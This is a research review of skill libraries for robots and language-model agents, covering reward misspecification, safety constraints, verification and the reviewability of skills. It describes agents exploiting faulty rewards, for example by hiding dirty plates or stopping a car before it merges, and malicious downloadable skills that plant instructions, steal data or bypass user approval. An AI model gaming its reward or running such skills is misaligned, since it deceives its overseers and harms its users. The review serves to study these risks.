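Reviewing the skills one by one can't find these failures, and reviewing sequences soon becomes impractical. A library of 17 skills has 289 ordered pairs and about 1.4 million sequences of five ($17^5$), before counting the objects the robot applies them to. Proofs about composed skills can cover many sequences at once, but only for dangers somebody has described precisely.

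### A reward that favours the wrong result

Suppose the owners reward the robot whenever its camera sees no dirty dishes. The robot learns to put the dirty plates in a cupboard. Opening the cupboard, carrying a plate and closing the door are all harmless, and the owners would have approved each one.

If the argument's premises were all true, a faulty reward could not lead to anything unacceptable. But a faulty reward makes the robot search for exceptions to those premises. A robot that chooses skills at random will rarely hide all the plates, but one rewarded for hiding them will do it every evening.

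Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how far agents exploit faulty rewards. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards, called proxies, across four simulated environments, and compared the proxy reward each agent earned with a true reward that measured what the designers wanted. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, the noise in its observations and how finely it could act. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

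In one example, a car controlled by the agent has to join a motorway. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, and the true goal is a short average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before merging so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

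Pan and colleagues varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's accelerations in the traffic simulation. With coarser rounding, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward was higher. This suggests that a library of coarse skills might also make it harder for an agent to exploit a faulty reward.

That inference is doubtful. A skill library commits the agent to each choice for several steps and gives it competent movements that it would otherwise have to discover, whereas rounding does neither. Gehring and colleagues' two-legged robot could act through only a few numbers, yet it cleared hurdles that the flat agent could not. If more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, such a library could make the problem worse. The rounding test also covered only one of the four environments.

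Some exploits need only coarse actions, such as stopping a car. In a simulated pandemic, Pan and colleagues' agent could only raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions, and it still learned policies that did badly on the true reward.

### Putting preferences into the skills

Researchers have also tried to influence which skills enter the library. Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score of 1 for desirable states and 0 for undesirable ones. For the cheetah, a model trained on images and text produces the score by comparing each camera image with the phrases "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". FoG's cheetah flipped less often than the cheetah of any other method that learned varied movements, and it visited about as many states as METRA's.

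A competing method, DoDont, learns from videos of what the robot should and should not do. Its cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes because the network that judged the states relied on the colour of the ground instead of the cheetah's posture. FoG's scores were also imperfect, and when Yang and colleagues added random errors to them, flips became more frequent. They acknowledge that FoG is poorly suited to judging a whole process because it judges one state at a time. It could penalise a robot for lying on its back but would have trouble recognising that a stove has been on for too long.

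Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, have people compare pairs of recorded movements and train a network to predict which one they prefer. The skills then learn from the sum

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{preference}} + r_{\text{diversity}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives skills that people like better but that differ less from one another. An earlier method from the same group, in *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023), used preferences only to pick out desirable regions and then learned skills within them. Hussonnois and colleagues object that a robot may reach a good place in a bad way. One of their illustrations is a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

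They also tested what happens when a new high-level policy uses the finished skills. On a flat map with four hazardous areas, the agent received a reward only for reaching a goal and no information about the hazards. The cost measures how much it entered them:

| Skills | Goals reached (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and diversity together (HaSD) | 98.5 | 6.7 |
| Diversity only (LSD) | 99.5 | 12.0 |
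| Preferences first, then diversity (SMERL+PbRL) | 68.9 | 3.9 |
| Distinguishable skills (DIAYN) | 23.9 | 23.9 |

Preferences reduced the cost by 44% while the agent reached almost as many goals. This is the clearest evidence that a well-chosen library can make an agent safer on tasks whose rewards ignore safety. But the cost was still 6.7, even though the skills had learned to avoid the hazards. They had learned this on 75-step journeys starting at the centre of the map, whereas the new agent started anywhere and changed skill at every step, so it used the skills in new situations and sequences.

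The preferences in this experiment came from a program that knew where the hazards were. In another test, Hussonnois and colleagues supplied 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour and got similar but noisier results. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as safe as those learned without preferences. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) proposes asking people to label behaviour, for example as walking or jumping, and argues that labels work better than comparisons when there are many kinds of behaviour.

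If a designer can define the danger in advance, they can train the skills under an explicit constraint. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a 2025 study of skill discovery on real robots, the user defines a cost that is positive only in unsafe states, such as after a fall, and every skill's expected total cost must be zero or less. Because the constraint applies to the expected total, the robot may still fall occasionally if time spent upright has a negative cost that offsets the falls.

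*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) enforces safety constraints while each skill runs. A control barrier function continuously limits the agent's actions to keep it within a set of safe states. When the researchers randomly switched off the road-boundary constraints half the time, success rates fell in every environment. Success rates also fell when the agents kept the constraints but chose their skills at random, so the agents still needed a good high-level policy, even with safe skills.

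### Fewer accidents, fewer ways to recover

Another approach is to predict the risk of each skill just before running it. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses latent skills that each last ten steps. A network learns from demonstrations how likely a skill is to cause an accident in a given state. A skill that caused no accident may still have come close to one, so the training treats such cases as unlabelled rather than safe. Before each decision, the program draws 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk and draws new skills similar to those. It does this six times.

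Zhang and Guo compared reward with the number of accidents on two simulated robots, and an agent with the same skills but no risk predictor did substantially worse than their full method. As with PARROT, learning skills from demonstrations was not enough to keep the agent safe. On four robots, they also divided each method's reward per step by its total number of accidents. Their method scored highest on three, though its lead on the humanoid was only 0.72 to 0.71. On the fourth, a four-legged robot, a method called SMBPO scored 28.7 and theirs scored 23.5. SMBPO never learned to perform well on that robot, but an agent can score well on this measure by achieving little and having few accidents.

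In the extreme case, an agent avoids harm by standing still. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three flat agents trained with safety constraints never reached the goal in a maze for a four-legged robot. Their safety costs were low, between 6.8 and 19.4, mainly because the robot hardly moved. Similarly, one planner in Yin and colleagues' results completed only 2% of the long household tasks unsafely, but it completed only 4% of them at all. In SAFER's experiments, a very tight bound on the codes reduced both violations and success because the agent could no longer explore enough to solve the task. The best compromise on the task examined was a bound that allowed about 15% unsafe actions.

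A tight restriction can also remove the actions a robot needs once something has gone wrong. A robot whose arm is wedged between two shelves may have to scrape one to get free. A library learned from flawless demonstrations is unlikely to contain that movement, because the arm never gets stuck in them. SAFER's training may discourage it, since an action that moves the arm away from the box could be labeled "unsafe" if the arm is still touching it.

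Suppose a flat robot gets into trouble ten times in 1,000 tasks and recovers nine times, so it causes damage once. A robot with a fixed library gets into trouble only twice in the same number of tasks but can't recover, so it causes damage twice. The library has reduced dangerous situations by 80% but doubled the damage. Early in training, the robot with the library would probably cause less damage, because a flat robot still acting almost at random will get into trouble constantly and won't know how to recover either.

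Most of these experiments can't measure the loss. Zhang and Guo end each attempt at the first accident, so an agent gains nothing from being able to get up after a fall. They also tested Recovery RL, in which a separate policy takes over when danger is near, and it did worse than their method on all four robots. That result covers avoiding an accident at the last moment but not limiting the damage afterwards.

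A designer can add recovery skills to the library, but training them requires putting the robot in the situations it must recover from. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) argues more generally that an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe. It suggests collecting this experience where mistakes do little harm, such as in simulation, with the robot moving slowly, or with a person present.

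## What can be checked about skills and their combinations

The argument that a fixed library keeps a robot's behaviour acceptable starts with people reviewing each skill, and a review can have several aims. The owners of a household robot may want to understand a skill, which means knowing what it does in every situation where the robot can start it. They may want to predict which skills the robot will choose for a new task. If they come home to a flooded kitchen, they will want to work out what the robot did and why. A library can make one of these aims much easier to achieve without helping with another.

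Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to the functions in a software library, which a programmer can use without knowing how they work. They add that such abstractions can obscure important details, and a reviewer may need those details.

### Understanding a skill

Hand-written routines are the easiest to understand because a reviewer can read the code. But Dalal and colleagues' routine for grasping from above has four settings, so it alone would have 10,000 versions if each setting could take ten values.

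A discrete option with a learned policy has no readable program, so a reviewer has to watch it run. Its start set and stopping rule show where to test it and when it should end. Latent skills have no start set or stopping rule to guide testing. The sword-carrying humanoid's latent codes have 64 numbers each, and sorting them only by the sign of each number gives $2^{64}$ groups, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A reviewer can watch a sample of codes and label some of them "walk" or "strike", but the codes in between remain untested.

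The name of any kind of skill can be misleading. It usually describes what the skill was trained to do, but the policy produces an action in every state the robot reaches. Training shapes those actions mainly in states that came up during training. In other states, the network still outputs an action, with no indication that the situation is new. The start set doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only where a skill begins. For example, a child can walk into the room when the robot is halfway through "carry the pan to the table". A name can also omit useful behaviour, as with the simulated swimmer that turned corners by pushing forwards against a wall.

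Watching an agent in familiar situations is a weak guide to how it will act in others. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people watched ten recordings of an agent that started in one room of a small grid world, then predicted whether it would reach its goal from a different room. They were right 63% to 69% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the recordings. Other participants tried to pick out the agent's behaviour in the new room from a set of options, and their accuracy ranged from 4% to 36%. Recordings that showed the agent in more varied situations gave the best results on both tasks. The groups were small, with 10 to 21 people each. The agent had no skill library, but a reviewer who watches a single learned skill faces the same difficulty.

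### Predicting the robot's choices

A reviewer who understands all ten skills in a library perfectly still doesn't know which one the robot will run next. The high-level policy chooses the skill, and it is usually a neural network whatever kind of skills it chooses among. With a list of ten skills, the reviewer can at least give the network a situation and read off ten probabilities. With routines that have settings, the reviewer also has to predict the settings, and with latent skills, the reviewer has to predict a vector.

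Longer predictions are harder because each choice depends on the state in which the previous skill ended. A reviewer who predicts each choice correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

Checking every possible sequence of skills isn't feasible either. Ten skills used in ten decisions allow $10^{10}$ sequences, and inspecting one per second would take about 317 years. If start sets are narrow enough that only three of the ten skills can start wherever the previous one ends, there are $10 \times 3^9 = 196{,}830$ sequences, which would take a little over two days at the same rate. A designer who wants a reviewable library may therefore gain more from narrow start sets than from good names. But narrow start sets also remove behaviour, some of which the robot may need.

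### Reconstructing what happened

A skill library helps most with logging. Dalal and colleagues' skills each last 100 to 300 time steps, so a ten-line log with one skill per line covers 1,000 to 3,000 steps. Each line should include the skill's settings and what the robot sensed before and after it, because the name alone doesn't show whether the skill worked.

A log of latent codes means little to a person, but software can use it to reconstruct a robot's actions. If the robot also stored every other input to its low-level policy, an engineer investigating an incident can run the frozen network on the stored data and recover each average action. To recover the exact actions, the engineer also needs a log of any random noise in them. This works because the network hasn't changed since the incident. If the network kept learning, the engineer would need a copy saved at the time of the incident.

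Even a perfect log of a robot's choices doesn't contain the reasons for them. If one robot wipes the floor whenever it sees water and another wipes it at eight every morning, both produce the same log when somebody spills water at eight. The sequence "open cupboard, carry plate, close door" could come from a robot putting away clean plates or from one hiding dirty ones.

An engineer can tell the two floor-wiping robots apart by editing the water out of the stored camera image and checking whether the high-level policy still chooses to wipe. A log can't replace such tests, because it contains the policy's choices only for situations that occurred. A log of ten decisions, for example, is consistent with many different policies.

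### Studies with people

Researchers often say that hierarchies and policies written as programs are easier for people to follow, but few have measured this. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir and colleagues (2023) observe that nobody had evaluated the claim systematically for programs, and they propose an automatic test. One language model explains a program in ordinary language, a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and the score is how similarly the two programs behave. Deliberately obscured versions of programs for a strategy game consistently scored lower than the originals. The test takes little effort to run, but a language model may understand code that a robot's owner can't.

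*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant experiments with people. In its Minecraft task, a person built a house while a programmed helper collected materials and crafted parts. The helper's actions took varying numbers of time steps, as skills do. Two small decision trees controlled the helper. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the helper's next action. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, with four possible outcomes each.

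In the first experiment, 48 people each watched three episodes of about ten minutes. In one they received no explanation, in another a short phrase gave the current output of each tree, and in the third they saw the complete trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted the episode to ask multiple-choice questions. The phrase and the trees both helped people understand how the helper was currently making decisions. Only the trees significantly improved on no explanation when the questions were about the helper's next action or what it would do if its inputs were different.

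The phrase resembles a live log of skills, so the result supports the distinction between knowing what a robot is doing and predicting what it will do next. But the researchers report only that the trees helped prediction more than no explanation did, not more than the phrase did, so the phrase may have helped a little with prediction too.

In the second experiment, 30 experienced players built the house with the helper under all three conditions. The researchers divided them by how fast they had built the house alone. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the phrase than with either the trees or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer when they had an explanation, and longer still when they saw both trees instead of one. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display took these players more time than it saved. The researchers chose the division after looking at the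 data, so the difference between the groups is less certain.

People also rated the helper as more intelligent when they could see its trees, even though it ran the same program in every condition. These ratings are therefore a poor substitute for questions with right and wrong answers.

A later paper, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people can correct an agent in the cooking game Overcooked. The agent chose among multi-step actions such as fetching an onion or serving soup. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Four groups played with an agent controlled by a learned decision tree, which had only two or three outcomes after the researchers removed redundant branches. Between rounds, one group could edit the tree and another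 could only look at it. A third group saw the tree after the program had retrained it on their play, and a fourth never saw it. The fifth group played with a neural network that nobody could inspect.

Participants scored no better when they could see the agent's decision tree than when the same tree was hidden. Editing the tree did improve scores, but only in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more in that kitchen. This is some evidence that people can improve an agent by changing which multi-step actions it chooses, without changing the actions themselves.

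The neural network beat all four tree groups in the kitchen where players had to cooperate, and three of the four in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. It was also a stronger player to begin with, having scored 403 and 295 in the two kitchens with simulated partners, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of skill. With ten people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

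*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also tested a readable policy tree with human partners in Overcooked. The complete system had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, ahead of two reduced versions of itself. The benefit came from the agent predicting what the person would do, and the reward doesn't measure whether the person could predict the agent.

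Another way to help people catch mistakes is to tell them what an action is for. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) studied a program that recommended moves in games, some of them poor. In groups of 15, people who also saw the subgoal behind a recommendation avoided the bad ones much more often than those who saw only the recommendation or a different kind of explanation. A well-named skill might help in the same way, since "reach the stairs" names both a skill and a subgoal. But the people in the study made every move themselves, while a robot's owner would have to notice the mistake and step in while the robot was moving.

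None of these experiments had people predict the actions of both a flat agent and an agent with a skill library on the same task, so the claim that a library makes an agent more predictable is largely untested. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people predict a car's actions with and without an explanation of its policy. Researchers could adapt this design to compare the two kinds of agent.

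### What a clean test record shows

Reviewers who can't predict an agent can still test it. Suppose a skill fails with probability $p$ each time and passes 300 independent trials without a failure. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. This assurance is modest, because the skill that breaks one plate in 200 would still pass 300 trials about 22% of the time.

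The calculation also requires trials that are independent and drawn from the situations the robot will work in. Three hundred runs with the same plate and cupboard are closer to one trial than to 300. If 2% of real situations never come up in testing and the skill always fails in them, its real failure rate is at least 2%, no matter how many tests it passes.

Whole sequences can be tested in the same way. To be 95% confident that a particular sequence succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs without a failure. Testing all $10^{10}$ ten-step sequences from a library of ten skills would take 590 billion runs.

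### Testing skills separately

Engineers usually deal with this problem by giving each part its own requirement and testing the parts separately. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for reinforcement learning, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) is an extended version of that paper.

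Each skill $c$ is an option with a set of entry states, all contained in its start set, a set of exit states, and a time limit. It succeeds if it reaches an exit state in time. If any of one skill's exit states is an entry state of another skill, then all of the first skill's exit states must be, so the same skills are available next whichever exit state it reaches.

This condition allows a much smaller, high-level model of the problem. It treats all states in which the same skills can start as a single state, and adds one state for reaching the goal and one for failure. Running skill $c$ leads to the next model state with probability $p_c$ and to failure with probability $1 - p_c$. The high-level policy $\mu$ chooses a skill in each model state.

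Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry states, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{goal} \mid \mu) \ \geq\ P_{\text{model}}(\text{goal} \mid \mu)$$

The proof goes through the skills one at a time. Each skill succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from any entry state the previous skill leaves the robot in, so the real probability of completing the skills up to that point is never below the model's. For a fixed sequence of skills, the model's probability is the product of the values of $p_c$. Five skills that each succeed with probability at least 0.95 guarantee only $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ overall. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each skill needs about 0.99, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$.

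A skill must meet the requirement from every entry state, and a good average over them isn't enough. Suppose a skill has 100 entry states, always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the other. Its average success rate is 99%, but if the skill before it always ends in the state where it fails, the sequence fails every time.

With that condition met, testing skills separately takes far fewer trials than testing every sequence. For any sequence of ten skills to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill needs a success probability of about 0.995. To be 95% confident about all ten skills together, a tester can require 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 1,033 trials per skill without a failure. A total of 10,330 trials then covers every permitted sequence, compared with 590 billion if each sequence is tested. However, the trials must start from each skill's worst entry state. If that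 state is unknown, the tester has to repeat the trials for every entry state.

The framework works best with discrete options, because a routine with settings needs a success probability that holds for every setting the high-level policy may pick, and a latent skill needs one that holds for every latent code.

### Dividing up a requirement

A designer usually starts with a requirement for the whole task and has to decide how reliable each skill should be. Neary and his co-authors compute this by looking for the smallest total of the $p_c$ for which some high-level policy reaches the goal with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of failure. Let $x(s,c)$ be the expected number of times skill $c$ starts in model state $s$. For every state other than the goal and failure,

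$$\sum_c x(s,c) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0] + \sum_{(s',c') \to s} x(s',c')\,p_{c'}$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and the sum on the right covers every skill that leads to $s$. The equation makes the number of skills started in a state equal to the number of arrivals there. The expected number of arrivals at the goal must be at least $1 - \delta$. Because the unknown $x$ and $p$ multiply each other, the problem is harder than an ordinary linear one, but standard software can solve it for a small model.

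Some skills may be unable to meet their requirements, so the program alternates between planning and training. It trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement, estimates the new success rate from 300 test runs and plans again. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the program treats the latest success rate as the best that skill can achieve. The program stops when the predicted success of the whole task is high enough or no solution remains.

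The main experiment used a grid labyrinth with 12 skills, most of which cross a single room. The agent had to get from one corner to another with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava ended the attempt. Each action had a 10% chance of producing a different action's effect.

The shortest route used four skills and led through the lava rooms. After 600,000 training steps, the program required a success probability of about 0.97 from two of these skills and 1.0 from the others. One of the first two had to cross a lava room, and it never got above about 0.88 because the agent sometimes slipped. No route through that room could therefore reach the overall target of 0.95, however good the other skills were. After 800,000 steps, the program switched to a longer route without lava. This route used five skills, each required to reach 0.99, and together they met the overall target.

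The agent with skills needed fewer than two million steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because only the agent with skills had been told the entry and exit states. The predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones throughout training, which is more relevant to a reviewer.

The method also worked when the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings. The skill for the lava room reached 0.94, the predicted success of the short route was 0.91, and the program again switched to the longer route. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through a labyrinth with simulated physics. The skills met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy still failed after more than 13 million.

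These results support the method, but they don't guarantee how well the trained agents will perform. The 300 test runs started from randomly drawn entry states, so they estimate a skill's average success rate, while the theorem requires its lowest success rate from any entry state. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. The 2021 paper by Neary and colleagues mentions using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error. With 300 runs and 95% confidence, that margin is about seven percentage points, too wide to distinguish a success rate of 0.99 from one of 0.95. An exact calculation gives a tighter bound when every run succeeds, but even if each of the five skills had succeeded in all 300 runs, a tester could be 95% confident only that the whole route succeeds with probability of at least about 0.93.

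### Reusing tested skills

A reviewer of a fixed library also wants old tests to remain useful for new tasks. The 2023 paper tested this with four ball-rolling labyrinths built from the same six rooms in different arrangements. The agent learned three skills in the first labyrinth. In the second, it reused two of them and had to learn only one more. By the fourth, it already had every skill it needed, and before the ball had moved in that labyrinth, the model predicted that those skills would meet the 0.95 requirement.

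The fourth labyrinth is the clearest case of checking a new combination of frozen skills in advance. The prediction depends on each room behaving as it did in the earlier tests. The researchers also had to measure the position given to each skill from the start of the room instead of the start of the labyrinth, so that the skill received the same inputs wherever the room appeared. A kitchen is rarely identical on two days, so the entry states for a robot's skill there would have to cover every arrangement of furniture, people and pets that affects the skill.

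The guarantee also covers only what the designer counts as success. A skill that breaks a vase but reaches its exit state in time has succeeded unless the designer has defined breaking a vase as a failure. Neary and his co-authors note that requirements about the order of events can also take this form, so the model could include a rule such as turning off the burner before leaving the kitchen, but somebody still has to think of the rule. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because the model treats every skill that runs out of time as a failure of the whole task, so a robot that can get up and try again may do better than its guarantee.

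Skills can be tested in advance and also constrained while they run, for example with control barrier functions. A barrier can block a dangerous action in a state that nobody tested, if the designer has described the danger correctly. It may also prevent the skill from reaching its exit, so success rates must be measured with the barrier on.

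## Skill libraries of language-model agents

Since 2023, developers have also given skills to agents that run on large language models. These skills are usually program code or instructions in English. A reviewer can judge a neural-network skill only by running it, but can read these skills before an agent uses them, which seems to make them much easier to review.

### From programs to instructions

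Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early language-model agent with a skill library. It plays Minecraft, where DreamerV3 collected diamonds without such a library. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager as writing skills as executable code, verifying them and storing them in a growing library. Voyager improves by adding skills while its language model stays the same, whereas in an agent with frozen skills only the high-level policy improves.

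Researchers now use "skill" for other things too. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers and finds six meanings: program code, written lessons, folders of instructions, additional network weights, records of past attempts, and labels for an agent's abilities. People can read all of these except the weights, which they can only test through the agent's behaviour. The subject has grown quickly, with two of the papers dating from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

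Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a format for such skills in October 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load when needed. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. Two days later, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex.

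Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a short block of metadata, including the skill's name and description, followed by instructions for the agent. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the example of a folder on the company's brand, with a separate file about slide decks and a script for applying a template.

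An agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup it reads only each skill's name and description. If a user asks for a slide deck and the brand skill's description seems to fit, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md file. It opens the other files or runs the script only if the task requires it. Loading in stages saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. With 200 skills that each have a 50-word description and 2,000 words of instructions, the agent starts with 10,000 words instead of 410,000.

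The description works like an option's start set, but much less strictly. The language model decides whether the description fits, so it may load a skill in the wrong situation or fail to load one it needs. Unlike an option, which contains its own policy, a SKILL.md file contains instructions that the language model has to interpret. A frozen file may therefore lead to different actions if a developer switches to a newer model.

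### Advice and limits

A library of this kind restricts an agent only if the agent can't act without it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run code and work with files, so if its library has a brand skill but nothing about compressing images, it can still write a program to compress them. Its skills are advice, and the command line plays the same role as the basic actions in the grid robot's library, so the skills impose at most a soft limit.

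The metadata can include a list of tools approved for the skill, such as tools for reading files or running certain commands. But according to the specification, as Willison quotes it, this field is experimental and support for it may vary. A designer who needs a hard limit on tool use has to build it into the agent's software.

A library limits an agent that can act only by calling the library's functions. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a planner for household tasks that works this way. Each skill has a contract that lists its preconditions, operation, output, a check on that output, and known failure modes. The planner picks skills that are relevant to the task and can start in the current state, then joins them into a sequence. One skill may follow another only if the earlier skill supplies something the later one needs, in a form it accepts. The planner can insert a converter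 between two skills whose formats don't match, but it can't create a missing household action. A separate maintenance program can rewrite skills, so the limit is fixed only between maintenance runs.

The number of functions an agent has is a poor measure of how much they limit it. An agent with one function that runs any command can do far more than an agent with a hundred narrow functions. Agents can also combine functions. If one function writes files and another runs programs, the agent has something close to a command line.

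Adding a skill to a limiting library can make new behaviour possible, while adding one to an advisory library only raises the probability of behaviour the agent could already produce. If a dangerous skill is removed from an advisory library, the agent can still do the same thing without it.

### Training an agent to choose and write skills

*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to choose, use and write skills. Its main test was ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent reads a description of its surroundings and replies with actions such as going to a countertop or picking up a plate. The agent has up to 50 steps per task and receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

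Each skill consists of a written strategy and a description of when it is useful. At the start of a task, the model writes a search query, and a small frozen network finds the five skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the query. The model ranks these five, and the program adds the top strategy to the model's instructions. After the attempt, the model writes a new skill about what it learned. The skill enters the library only if the attempt succeeded.

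The library is advisory, since the instructions present the strategy as a possibly outdated lesson from similar tasks. The simulation sets the hard limit by listing the actions the model must choose from at each step.

A single reward $r$, the outcome of the attempt, drives all the training. The model receives $r$ itself for its actions and its search query. To train the ranking, the program keeps a running score for each skill,

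$$U(s) \leftarrow 0.95\,U(s) + 0.05\,r$$

and rewards the model for ranking skills in order of this score. The program updates all five skills it found, including the four that the model didn't use. A high score therefore shows that a skill tends to turn up in searches for tasks the agent completes, which doesn't prove that the skill helped.

For writing a new skill, the reward is

$$R = r - \hat{U}$$

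where $\hat{U}$ is the highest score among the five skills. If that score is 0.9, the model receives 0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a failure. Shi and colleagues would ideally reward a skill for improving later attempts, but those attempts have not happened yet, so they use this difference as an approximation.

The approximation is rough. The learning algorithm compares the reward of each of 16 attempts at the same task with the average of all 16, so subtracting $\hat{U}$ matters only when different attempts find skills with different top scores. If $\hat{U}$ is the same in all 16, the model learns to write the kind of skill it wrote after successful attempts.

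The agent with the complete method succeeded far more often than an agent trained without a library:

| ALFWorld task | Success without library (%) | Success with Skill1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 71.5 | 98.6 |
| Clean an object and place it | 94.9 | 97.3 |
| Heat an object and place it | 70.7 | 99.2 |
| Cool an object and place it | 71.5 | 96.1 |
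| Place two objects | 65.5 | 96.0 |
| Average | 80.9 | 97.5 |

As in the robot-arm experiments, the benefit depends on the agent used for comparison. GiGPO, a stronger learning algorithm, reached 90.8% without skills, which is about 60% of the way from 80.9% to Skill1's 97.5%. RetroAgent, an earlier method with skills, reached 94.9%. Skill1's lead over RetroAgent is small but statistically significant, with three training runs for each method. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the two were almost equal, at 82.9% and 82.3%.

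Training the model to rank and write skills also helped. When Shi and colleagues kept the library but removed the rewards for ranking and writing, success on ALFWorld fell to 90.2%.

One example shows how a written skill can reduce exploration. An agent had to heat a plate in a kitchen with a microwave and stove burners. The burners didn't work for plates, but nothing in the task revealed this. The agent found a skill from an earlier task, which included the fact that the microwave had worked and the burners had not, and it finished in six actions. Unlike a robot's walking skill, this one helped the agent by preventing a mistake. It also included the microwave's location in the earlier kitchen, which could mislead the agent in a different one.

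Shi and colleagues warn that agents that collect their own skills may behave in ways that are hard to predict or audit. A library without constraints could store harmful sequences of actions, and it gives attackers a new place to plant instructions. They recommend human oversight and a restricted set of actions. Restricting the actions suits an advisory library because it limits what the agent can do regardless of what its skills contain.

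Human oversight would be difficult during training. Between steps 20 and 60, the library grew from 915 skills to 3,899. At about seven minutes per step, a reviewer would have had to read one new skill every five or six seconds to keep up. The list that a reviewer has approved also keeps changing, because once the library holds 5,000 skills, the program makes room by removing the skill with the lowest value of $U(s)\log n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is how often the model has selected the skill. Because $\log 1 = 0$, a skill selected only once scores zero however well it worked.

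An advantage of written skills is that a reviewer can search them for behavior that exploits a faulty reward. If the robot that hid dirty plates in a cupboard had written down its skills, its library might have included a sentence recommending this. Nobody could find such a strategy by reading the weights of a neural network. The search works only if the agent accurately describes what earned the reward.

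### Scanning for malicious skills

Many people download skills written by strangers. Malicious skills can steal passwords or other data, or run commands the user never authorised. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, about one in 627. It also cites a report by the technology company Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace, roughly a fifth of its skills. The study counts only confirmed cases, so it may miss some malicious skills, but the difference also suggests that the risk depends heavily on where and when someone downloads a skill.

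Ou and colleagues built a scanner, SKILLLITE, that uses a language model small enough to run on a local computer. Conventional software first searches all of a skill's files for sensitive operations, such as reading passwords, contacting outside servers or trying to bypass the user's approval. The language model then reads SKILL.md, infers what the skill is for and which abilities it should need, and judges whether the sensitive operations fit that purpose. For example, network access makes sense in a skill for publishing a website but looks suspicious in one for formatting documents.

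On two large test sets, SKILLLITE missed 3.9% and 13.2% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones. On a third set, which combined the 157 confirmed malicious skills from public registries with 299 harmless ones, it missed 26.3% of the malicious skills. Most of its errors on that set involved malicious skills whose sensitive operations seemed to fit their stated purpose.

Malicious skills are rare in the collection of 98,380, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. The table applies the rates from the third test set to the whole collection, assuming that the 157 confirmed cases are the only malicious ones:

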